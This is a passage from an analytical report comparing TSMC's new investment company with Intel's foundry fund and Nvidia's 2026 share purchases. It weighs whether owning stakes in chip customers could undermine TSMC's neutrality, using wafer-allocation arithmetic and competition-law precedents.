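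A slump in AI would reduce the value of TSMC's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time as it reduced TSMC's orders. Even losing the whole $1 billion would be a minor problem compared with idle factories. TSMC is building factories partly to meet demand that the two companies help to create.

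## How Intel and Nvidia invested in the companies around them

Intel announced a similar fund on 7 February 2022, almost five years before TSMC. The $1 billion fund was for companies whose technology could help Intel's new foundry business. Nvidia has no foundry, but it has put far more money into its customers and suppliers. In the nine months to 25 October 2026, it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares.

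### Intel's $1 billion foundry fund

For decades, Intel's factories made almost only Intel's own processors. In March 2021 its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, set up Intel Foundry Services to make chips for other companies too. Customers had reason to consider it because TSMC and Samsung had been short of capacity since the second half of 2020, as Global Venturing noted when the fund launched.

Chip designers want software, circuit blocks and packaging methods that already work with a foundry's processes, but the firms that sell these products would rather wait until a new foundry has customers. TSMC had spent years building up its catalogue of them, and Intel hoped that investing in the firms that sell them would help it catch up.

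Randhir Thakur, then president of Intel's foundry business, wrote that the fund would focus on chiplets and on design across several instruction sets. Chiplets are small chips that engineers combine in a single package instead of making one large chip. An instruction set is the set of basic commands a processor can carry out. Intel owns most of the rights to x86, the instruction set used in most PCs and servers. It offered to make x86 designs as well as designs based on Arm and RISC-V, which is free to use. DatacenterDynamics saw the x86 offer as Intel's way to compete with foundries that had better manufacturing technology.

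The company's venture arm, Intel Capital, handled the investments. Companies could apply through the foundry's website. Staff checked whether the technology suited the fund, then carried out due diligence. Intel Capital said that support could include buying shares, collaborating on technology or paying for development work. Paying for development suits an established supplier that would adapt its product to Intel's process for a fee but doesn't want a new shareholder.

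Intel Capital had invested more than $5 billion in 120 chip companies over 30 years, an average of about $42 million each. At that rate, investing $1 billion would have taken about six years.

### Where Intel's money went

Few investments can be tied to the fund. Intel Capital named Fabric8Labs and Motivo as recent investments when it described the fund, but did not clearly say that the fund had paid for them. Fabric8Labs prints small copper parts, such as cooling plates for chips, and Motivo makes AI software that improves chip layouts. Neither was likely to order many wafers, so they could help Intel's foundry only if Intel or its customers used their technology.

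Intel also announced partnerships with the RISC-V companies Andes, Esperanto, SiFive and Ventana. News reports mentioned these partnerships alongside the fund, but they weren't investments. Intel's commitment to RISC-V also proved shaky. In August 2022 it launched Pathfinder, a set of tools for RISC-V designers, and closed it about five months later.

It is unclear how much of the $1 billion Intel actually spent. Intel Capital was already investing in chip companies, so outsiders can't easily tell a foundry investment from one it would have made anyway.

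Little evidence suggests that Intel's shareholdings brought it wafer orders. Intel Capital was an early investor in Astera Labs, which TSMC's funds also backed, and Astera has its chips made at TSMC. Intel Capital invested before the 2022 fund, so this is only indirect evidence. The best-known customers that Intel's foundry announced in its first years were MediaTek, Microsoft and Amazon, all far too large to need a startup fund.

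The push for chiplets had a clearer result in UCIe, a common standard for connecting them. Intel launched it in March 2022 with nine other companies, including TSMC and Samsung. Thakur had said such a standard would let designers combine chiplets from different foundries. UCIe can therefore help a customer use Intel for one part of a product, but it helps TSMC's customers just as much.

In January 2025 Intel announced that it would turn Intel Capital into an independent fund. Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive that March, dropped the plan in April and said that Intel would instead sell some of its holdings and choose new investments more carefully while it repaired its finances. Startups that had accepted Intel's money as a sign of long-term support now had an investor trying to raise cash. TSMC is in much better financial health, but its investment company will also depend on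 its parent's priorities.

### What the fund couldn't fix

Investing in software startups could not fix Intel's larger problem, which was that customers doubted it could make advanced chips on time. Its 10-nanometre process had arrived about three years late, and in 2020 it admitted that the next one was about a year behind. In 2024 it had TSMC make the main computing chiplets for two of its own PC processor families.

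The fund was also small next to the foundry business's losses, which were about $7.0 billion in 2023, $13.4 billion in 2024 and $10.3 billion in 2025. Even if Intel had spent the full $1 billion, that would have equalled about 3 per cent of the total. Eight days after announcing the fund, Intel also agreed to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry with hundreds of customers, for $5.4 billion. It dropped the deal in August 2023 because China had not approved it, and paid Tower $353 million in compensation.

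In July 2025, more than three years after launching its $1 billion fund, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon its future 14A process unless it won a significant outside customer. A month later the US government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion.

In late 2026, TSMC's capacity shortage may be helping Intel's foundry more than the fund did, because chip designers who can't get enough wafers from TSMC have a reason to try Intel.

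TSMC's investment company doesn't have to persuade designers to trust TSMC's factories, so Intel's disappointing results are weak evidence of whether TSMC can choose good startups. But they suggest that owning shares in a company does little to win its orders when the manufacturing is in doubt.

### How much Nvidia has invested

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, almost 12 times the $4.95 billion it spent in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That was nearly as much as the $61.2 billion it spent on buying back its own shares.

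Its holdings have tripled since January:

| Nvidia's holdings | 25 January 2026 | 26 July 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shares in listed companies | $12.9 billion | $42.8 billion | $44.2 billion |
| Mainly stakes in private companies | $22.3 billion | $51.2 billion | $65.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$35.1 billion** | **$93.9 billion** | **$109.7 billion** |

The January and July figures come from Nvidia (2026), and the October ones from webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026).

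Rising share prices account for much of the growth. Between January and July, Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded gains of $23.7 billion. Because it sold so little, most of the gain was on paper. In the following three months it bought about $15.7 billion more, but its gains fell to $1.8 billion.

Estimates of Nvidia's total investment vary widely. *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the research firm PitchBook counted $189 billion in 2026, with $172 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and the rest in 27 other deals. PitchBook's figure is more than three times what Nvidia reported spending and well above the value of everything it held in October. PitchBook probably counted whole funding rounds, including other investors' money, or sums that Nvidia had promised but not yet paid.

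Nvidia planned to invest about $10 billion in Anthropic alongside the IPO. If it did, it supplied 38 per cent of the placement and 20 times as much as TSMC. Nvidia had already promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025, and it isn't clear whether the later plan was in addition to that promise.

Nvidia also guarantees other companies' debts and leases, which costs it nothing unless they fail to pay. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, put its credit guarantees at $118 billion in November, of which $105 billion supported a single data-centre project in Ohio. Parekh put the guarantees at $530 billion, but Kress's figure, from Nvidia's earnings call, is safer to use.

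### Following the money to a customer: CoreWeave

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that buys GPUs, often with borrowed money, and rents out the computing power. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares at $87.20 each. *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also agreed to pay for up to $6.3 billion of any capacity that CoreWeave can't rent to others through 2032.

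The second promise may matter more than the first because it makes banks more willing to lend. A bank that lends to a neocloud worries that the neocloud's computers will stand idle. If Nvidia has agreed to rent them, the bank can count on the neocloud having some income. CoreWeave spends much of what it raises on Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia pays TSMC to make them. CoreWeave then repays the bank with the rent it collects from AI developers.

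If a neocloud sold $2 billion of shares to Nvidia, borrowed $6 billion and spent 60 per cent of the total on Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia would receive $4.8 billion. Nvidia reported that it kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to October. At that rate, it would make about $3.6 billion on the sale before overheads and tax, which is more than the $2 billion it would lose if the shares became worthless.

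This arithmetic overstates the benefit of the investment, because it assumes that Nvidia would not have sold the processors otherwise. When AI processors are scarce, another customer would probably buy them. The investment then mainly affects who gets the processors, although Nvidia may still gain from having more independent cloud companies to sell to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips, while a neocloud that relies on Nvidia's financing has good reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

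Nvidia's sales figures fit that explanation. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of a company filing, divides Nvidia's data-centre revenue into two groups. Sales to the largest cloud companies were $60.1 billion, which works out to growth of about 71 per cent in a year. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew by 195 per cent, to $47.5 billion. Nvidia's financing may have helped sales to the second group grow faster, but that group includes many customers that received no financing.

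Nvidia's risks are connected because it owns shares in both CoreWeave and OpenAI, one of CoreWeave's customers. If OpenAI cut its spending, Nvidia could sell fewer processors, lose money on both holdings and have to pay for CoreWeave's idle computers. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" to a slump. The $6.3 billion promise alone wouldn't do much harm, since Nvidia earned that much in about nine days last quarter.

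TSMC already benefits from such deals through Nvidia's wafer orders, so it has little reason to copy them.

### Following the money to a supplier: Intel

One of Nvidia's largest supplier deals was with Intel. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of new Intel shares at $23.28 each, and it completed the purchase that December. It got about 215 million shares, roughly 4 per cent of the company.

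Nvidia bought $5 billion of new shares from Intel, so Intel could use the money to build factories or repay debt. Intel also agreed to make x86 server processors to Nvidia's specifications, and Nvidia will buy these processors and build them into its AI systems. Intel will buy graphics chiplets from Nvidia and sell PC processors that contain them.

The agreement supported joint products but didn't commit Nvidia to having its own GPUs made in Intel's factories. Nvidia's investment in Intel was five times the size of Intel's ecosystem fund, yet Nvidia kept its most important manufacturing at TSMC.

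Two later deals look more like what TSMC might do with its suppliers. In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers for optical links. The investments gave the suppliers cash to expand. Nvidia also promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of their products and received rights to some of their future capacity. Each investment was four times the ceiling for TSMC's investment company, so TSMC would have to look for smaller laser makers or materials firms.

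Kress said on the November earnings call that Nvidia's suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital. But Nvidia supports its suppliers much more through promises to buy than through shareholdings. Its supply commitments rose in a quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, and that total is more than three times the value of all its shareholdings. Some of that money will presumably go to TSMC.

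### What Nvidia offers startups

Nvidia can offer young companies GPUs as well as cash. An investor told Nolan that Huang had given startups access to computing power they could not otherwise get, and that for a while almost any startup that got a meeting with him could expect funding. TSMC's advanced wafers are similarly scarce, though a foundry would find it harder to give some customers special access.

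Nvidia can also absorb a promising rival. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a startup that designed chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Nvidia reported paying Groq $2.9 billion in the first half of the following financial year. TSMC could not do the same without becoming a chip designer and competing with its customers. That makes TSMC a less threatening investor than Nvidia for a founder who wants to stay independent.

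### Was TSMC filling Nvidia's place?

The dates don't support Parekh's claim of 16 November that TSMC was one of the first to step into the space left by the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive. Reports about Huang's private life appeared on Sunday 8 November (Garfinkle, *Jensen Huang is the AI boom's key man. Now, that's a problem*, 2026). TSMC's board met on Tuesday 10 November, while Huang was still in charge. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation the next day (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member*, 2026), and Nvidia announced it on 12 November.

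Two days is very little time to plan a new subsidiary and two large share purchases, though TSMC could in theory have been reacting to the weekend's news. The two events probably looked connected because Zhang explained the plan to reporters on 13 November, the day after Nvidia's announcement.

Nvidia hadn't clearly stepped back from investing either. Some investors thought Kress, who became interim chief executive, was more hesitant about deals than Huang. But on 17 November she called helping suppliers "a very great use of our capital", and Nvidia was among the buyers when Anthropic's placement closed three days later. The board brought Huang back on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

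TSMC's money could not have replaced Nvidia's. The $1.5 billion TSMC's board approved is about what Nvidia spent on shares in an average week between January and October. TSMC also did not offer to guarantee loans or rent unused computers, the kinds of support neoclouds had most feared losing.

The three programmes differ in purpose as well as size:

| | Intel's foundry fund | Nvidia's investing | TSMC's investment company |
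|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | $1 billion announced in 2022 | $58.1 billion of share purchases in nine months of 2026 | Up to $500 million approved in 2026 |
| **Targets** | Startups and established firms in design tools, circuit blocks, chiplets and packaging | AI developers, neoclouds, suppliers and startups | Chip startups and upstream suppliers, by Zhang's account |
| **Purpose** | Make a new foundry easier to use | Support demand for its processors and secure supplies | Find future large customers and strengthen supply |
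| **Known result** | Amount spent unclear; no clear link to major foundry orders | Holdings worth $109.7 billion; effect on sales hard to separate from the AI boom | No targets named at launch |

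## Whether owning shares in customers threatens TSMC's neutrality

TSMC says its customers trust it because it promised, when it opened in 1987, never to compete with them. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC wrote that it had never designed, made or marketed a chip under its own name. Owning part of a chip designer doesn't formally break the promise, because the designer still sells the chips as its own. But customers also expect a foundry not to favour some of them over others, which the promise doesn't cover.

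The investment company makes this second expectation harder to meet. If it found the next Nvidia, that startup would probably take business from Nvidia, and TSMC would be making chips for both while owning part of the startup.

### What TSMC could do for a customer it partly owns

If TSMC owned shares in customer A, whose AI processors compete with customer B's, it could give A wafers or packaging capacity that B also wanted. It could charge A less, or show A the design rules for a new process sooner. It could also tell A what it knows about B's next chip.

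TSMC already treats customers differently. It shows a new process to its largest customers years before production, but not to startups. A customer without this advantage can accept the arrangement because the advantage depends on order size, so it could earn the same treatment by ordering more. If a competitor had the advantage because TSMC owned shares in it, ordering more wouldn't help.

TSMC could also misuse B's information without leaking anything to A. An investment team judging whether a startup's processor will sell would like to know how good the competing chips will be in two years. TSMC's engineers may already know, because they are preparing to make those chips. If they told the investment team, TSMC would be using B's secrets to help choose a rival to invest in, even though nobody at the rival had seen them.

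### Leverage and dependence on Nvidia

Taiwanese commentators cited by IO+ think the AI stakes could help TSMC by giving it more leverage over capacity and prices and making it less reliant on Nvidia.

TSMC already has plenty of leverage over its customers. It had 69.9 per cent of the world foundry market in 2025, and Samsung, the next largest, had 7.2 per cent, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. TSMC puts its share at 40 per cent, but of a wider market that includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that make their own chips. A tiny shareholding in an AI developer adds little to this leverage. TSMC would gain more bargaining power over Nvidia from a second buyer willing to pay as much for the same wafers. OpenAI could become such a buyer through its own chip, whether or not TSMC holds its shares.

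TSMC does depend on Nvidia. A customer that TSMC calls "client A" bought NT$726.9 billion of chips and services in 2025, according to a Taiwan News report that user nl posted on the SemiWiki forum. That was 19 per cent of TSMC's revenue, up from 12 per cent in 2024. TSMC doesn't name the client, but Jensen Huang had said that Nvidia was now its largest customer. "Client B", presumably Apple, spent about NT$645 billion, or 17 per cent. DIGITIMES forecast that the two would together provide more than 40 per cent of revenue in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*.

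Nvidia's 19 per cent is below the 22 to 25 per cent that TSMC reported for its largest customer in each of the three previous years. Over those three years, however, the share of the ten largest customers rose from 68 to 76 per cent, so TSMC has come to depend more on a small group.

Startups will not change this soon. If Nvidia's orders in 2025 had stayed the same, other customers would have had to buy about NT$229 billion ($7.3 billion) more to bring its share down from 19 to 18 per cent. During a shortage, TSMC could lower that share faster by giving some of Nvidia's wafers to another customer. A customer in Nvidia's position would fear that, so TSMC can't pursue the commentators' goal this way and still call itself neutral.

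### Passive stakes and control

A passive stake gives its owner a share of a company's profits but no say in its decisions. A shareholder can control those decisions with far less than half the shares if many small investors own the rest.

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000), which mainly studies companies that own shares in competitors, shows why passive stakes and control need separate treatment. A company with a passive stake in a rival has less reason to compete hard, because it shares in the rival's earnings. A company with control can also make the rival compete less hard, and the rival's other shareholders bear part of the cost. If the controlling company owns 30 per cent and imposes a decision that costs the rival $10 million, it bears only $3 million of the loss. Partial ownership with full control can therefore harm competition more than a complete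 merger.

TSMC doesn't compete with chip designers, so those results don't carry over directly. The distinction between passive stakes and control does, but even a passive stake could threaten TSMC's neutrality, because it gives TSMC a motive to favour customer A. TSMC doesn't need control of A to do that, since it already decides who gets its wafers. Control would add a different problem, since TSMC could then stop A from ordering chips from Samsung or Intel.

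*Partial Vertical Ownership* (Greenlee and Raskovich, 2006) examines customers that hold passive stakes in their supplier. A customer that gets back part of the supplier's profit in effect receives a rebate on everything it buys, so it wants to buy more. The supplier responds by raising its price. With one supplier and similar customers, the two effects cancel out in the model and consumers are no better off. That case would fit Nvidia buying shares in TSMC. But a supplier that buys shares in its customers can also adjust its prices, so the size of a stake alone isn't enough to predict who will benefit.

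*Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) comes closest to the worry about TSMC. It examines when a company would buy part of a supplier or customer in order to foreclose a rival, meaning to cut it off from supplies or customers it needs. It finds that this depends heavily on who owned the target beforehand and on how well corporate governance protects the target's other shareholders.

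The incentive also depends on which company owns the stake. A customer that controls its supplier with a 30 per cent stake bears only 30 per cent of the supplier's lost sales and keeps all of its own gain. A supplier that owns 30 per cent of a customer bears all of its own lost sales and gets only 30 per cent of the customer's gain. TSMC is in the second position, which is the best economic reason to think its small stakes are fairly harmless.

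### What TSMC would gain by moving a wafer

TSMC's gain from moving one wafer from B to A has three parts:

*Net gain = (TSMC's stake × A's extra profit) + (TSMC's margin on A's wafer − its margin on B's wafer) − expected loss of future orders from B*

Suppose customer A earns an extra $20,000 from each additional wafer after paying TSMC and all its other costs. If TSMC owns 5 per cent of A, its share is $1,000. If TSMC earns the same margin on both customers, that is its gain from supplying the wafer to A instead of B, before any reaction from B. But if B's wafer earned TSMC $1,000 more than A's, this gain would disappear even if B never noticed the favouritism. On a wafer priced at $30,000, B could offset it by paying 3.3 per cent more.

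The last term is the cost of losing B's trust. Suppose TSMC moves 1,000 wafers, and its share of A's extra profit is $1 million. B normally buys 50,000 wafers a year, and TSMC earns $10,000 on each. If B found out, it would take a tenth of its orders elsewhere for five years, which would cost TSMC $250 million. Moving the wafers would pay only if the chance of B finding out and moving its orders were below 1 in 250.

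The table gives this break-even chance for two sizes of stake and two sizes of customer. If B is more likely than that to respond, TSMC loses money by favouring A.

| | 5% stake in A | 30% stake in A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ownership gain per wafer | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Ownership gain on 1,000 wafers | $1 million | $6 million |
| Break-even chance if B buys 50,000 wafers a year | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Break-even chance if B buys 5,000 wafers a year | 4% | 24% |

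On these numbers, a large customer has little to fear from a 5 per cent stake and not much from a 30 per cent one. A small customer is more exposed because TSMC loses less if it leaves. Its best protection is that larger customers might hear that TSMC had treated it unfairly and worry that TSMC would do the same to them.

The threat to leave is weaker during a shortage. Most customers then get fewer wafers than they ask for, so B may never learn that some of its wafers went to A. B may also have nowhere to go, because it would need to find a rival foundry with spare capacity and redesign its chip. Apple had strong reasons to leave Samsung, which made its iPhone processors and competed with it in smartphones. Apple sued Samsung in 2011 for copying the iPhone, but only began moving the processors to TSMC in 2014. When customers leave slowly, the supplier loses their business later, though a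 customer that has gone to the trouble of moving is also unlikely to return quickly.

Owning a stake in A gives TSMC little reason to offer it lower prices. A $1,000 discount on a wafer costs TSMC the full $1,000 and returns $50 through a 5 per cent stake, or $300 through a 30 per cent one. The discount makes sense only if it leads A to order more or keeps A in business, and TSMC might offer a promising startup the same help without owning a stake.

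The calculation changes when A is a startup whose future depends on its first chips. If 1,000 wafers arrive six months early, A might win a contract it would otherwise have lost, and its value might rise by $500 million. TSMC's 5 per cent stake would gain $25 million, and the break-even chance for the large customer would rise from 0.4 to 10 per cent. With a 30 per cent stake, TSMC would gain $150 million, and the break-even chance would be 60 per cent. A $500 million rise is plausible, given that Fractile's valuation rose by almost $6 billion in six months.

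The temptation to favour a customer is greatest when TSMC owns a large stake in a young company, and the investment company could buy such a stake. A $20 million investment in a startup worth $400 million would give TSMC 5 per cent. The Anthropic stake hardly matters by comparison. On the first set of assumptions, the 0.03 per cent reported by webindia123 would earn TSMC $6 a wafer, and Anthropic has no known order with TSMC for a chip of its own.

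### The safeguards TSMC has disclosed

TSMC's confidentiality rules allow only authorised staff to see a particular customer's engineering and production data. TSMC also holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, so outside auditors have examined how it protects information in general. The certificate doesn't establish whether someone who evaluates startups could be authorised to see a competitor's files. The confidentiality rules also don't cover how TSMC allocates scarce wafers, where owning shares in a customer creates the clearest temptation to favour it.

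Separate managers would help with both problems. VentureTech's managers work outside TSMC and can choose investments without seeing other customers' layouts or attending meetings about capacity. TSMC has not announced a similar arrangement for the investment company. If Zhang's department ran it, the same boss could oversee both Nvidia's account and the search for a company to succeed Nvidia.

One reply to the neutrality objection is that TSMC doesn't seek control. For example, its Anthropic shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

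This protects Anthropic from interference by TSMC. It does much less for Anthropic's competitors, because TSMC can favour a company without voting. A contract can also give a supplier influence that its shares don't. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Zinner pointed out that such rights don't prove that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. But if TSMC invests in a startup and signs a wafer agreement with it at the same time, outsiders will need the terms of both to judge whether the startup got special treatment.

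Owning shares in competing companies reduces the incentive to favour one of them. If TSMC also held 5 per cent of B, and B would have earned the same $20,000 from the wafer, TSMC would gain nothing by moving it to A. VentureTech's investments in both Ayar Labs and Celestial AI had this effect. But companies outside the portfolio could lose wafers to any company in it, and TSMC, which had 534 customers in 2025, can't own shares in all of them.

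TSMC could do more at little cost. It could limit each stake to a few per cent, keep the investment staff away from decisions about capacity, and let an outside auditor compare how quickly the customers it partly owns and its other customers get their wafers. The audit would be especially useful to small customers, who are least able to make that comparison themselves.

### How competition authorities treat minority stakes

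Merger law mostly concerns control. The European Commission can review an acquisition only if it gives the buyer the possibility of decisive influence over the company. In 2014 it proposed extending its powers to some smaller stakes, but the change was never made. Taiwan's Fair Trade Act treats a shareholding as a merger once it reaches a third of the voting shares or capital.

Some countries go further. Germany can review purchases of 25 per cent, and smaller ones that give the buyer significant influence over competition. Britain can review stakes that give the buyer "material influence" over a company. In 2013 its Competition Commission ordered the airline Ryanair to cut its stake in its rival Aer Lingus from 29.8 to 5 per cent, although Ryanair had failed to take control. A 5 per cent stake in a chip startup, without a board seat or special rights, would normally fall below all these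 thresholds.

American law has no such minimum. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if it may substantially lessen competition. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, but TSMC might struggle to claim that exemption for stakes it calls strategic. US authorities might not hear of a small purchase in advance, because companies have to notify them only of much larger purchases of voting shares.

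The closest precedent is a 1957 Supreme Court ruling on du Pont, a chemical company that owned 23 per cent of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics for cars. The court found that the stake had helped du Pont win General Motors' business and violated Section 7. Like du Pont, TSMC would be a supplier that owned part of its customer. But the court was protecting other suppliers, so the equivalent today would be Samsung or Intel losing a startup's orders because TSMC owned shares in the startup. A customer such as B would need a different argument.

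B might do better under the rules on dominant companies. EU law forbids a dominant company from putting trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by giving them worse terms for equivalent transactions, and Taiwan's Fair Trade Act also restricts unjustified discrimination. Neither rule requires TSMC to own a particular percentage of A. With about 70 per cent of the foundry market, TSMC would find it hard to deny that it is dominant, at least in advanced processes. It could still argue that A had ordered earlier, paid in advance or needed a different process, and B would struggle to rebut that without seeing A's contract.

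In September 2017 the European Commission asked TSMC for information about alleged anti-competitive practices in chip sales, reportedly after a complaint from GlobalFoundries. That inquiry concerned the way TSMC sold its services, not shareholdings, and GlobalFoundries was a competitor with little to lose by complaining. A chip designer would be accusing the company that makes its products, so customers may well keep their objections private. Customers who distrust TSMC could move orders to Samsung or Intel, but during a capacity shortage they may move simply because TSMC cannot take their orders.
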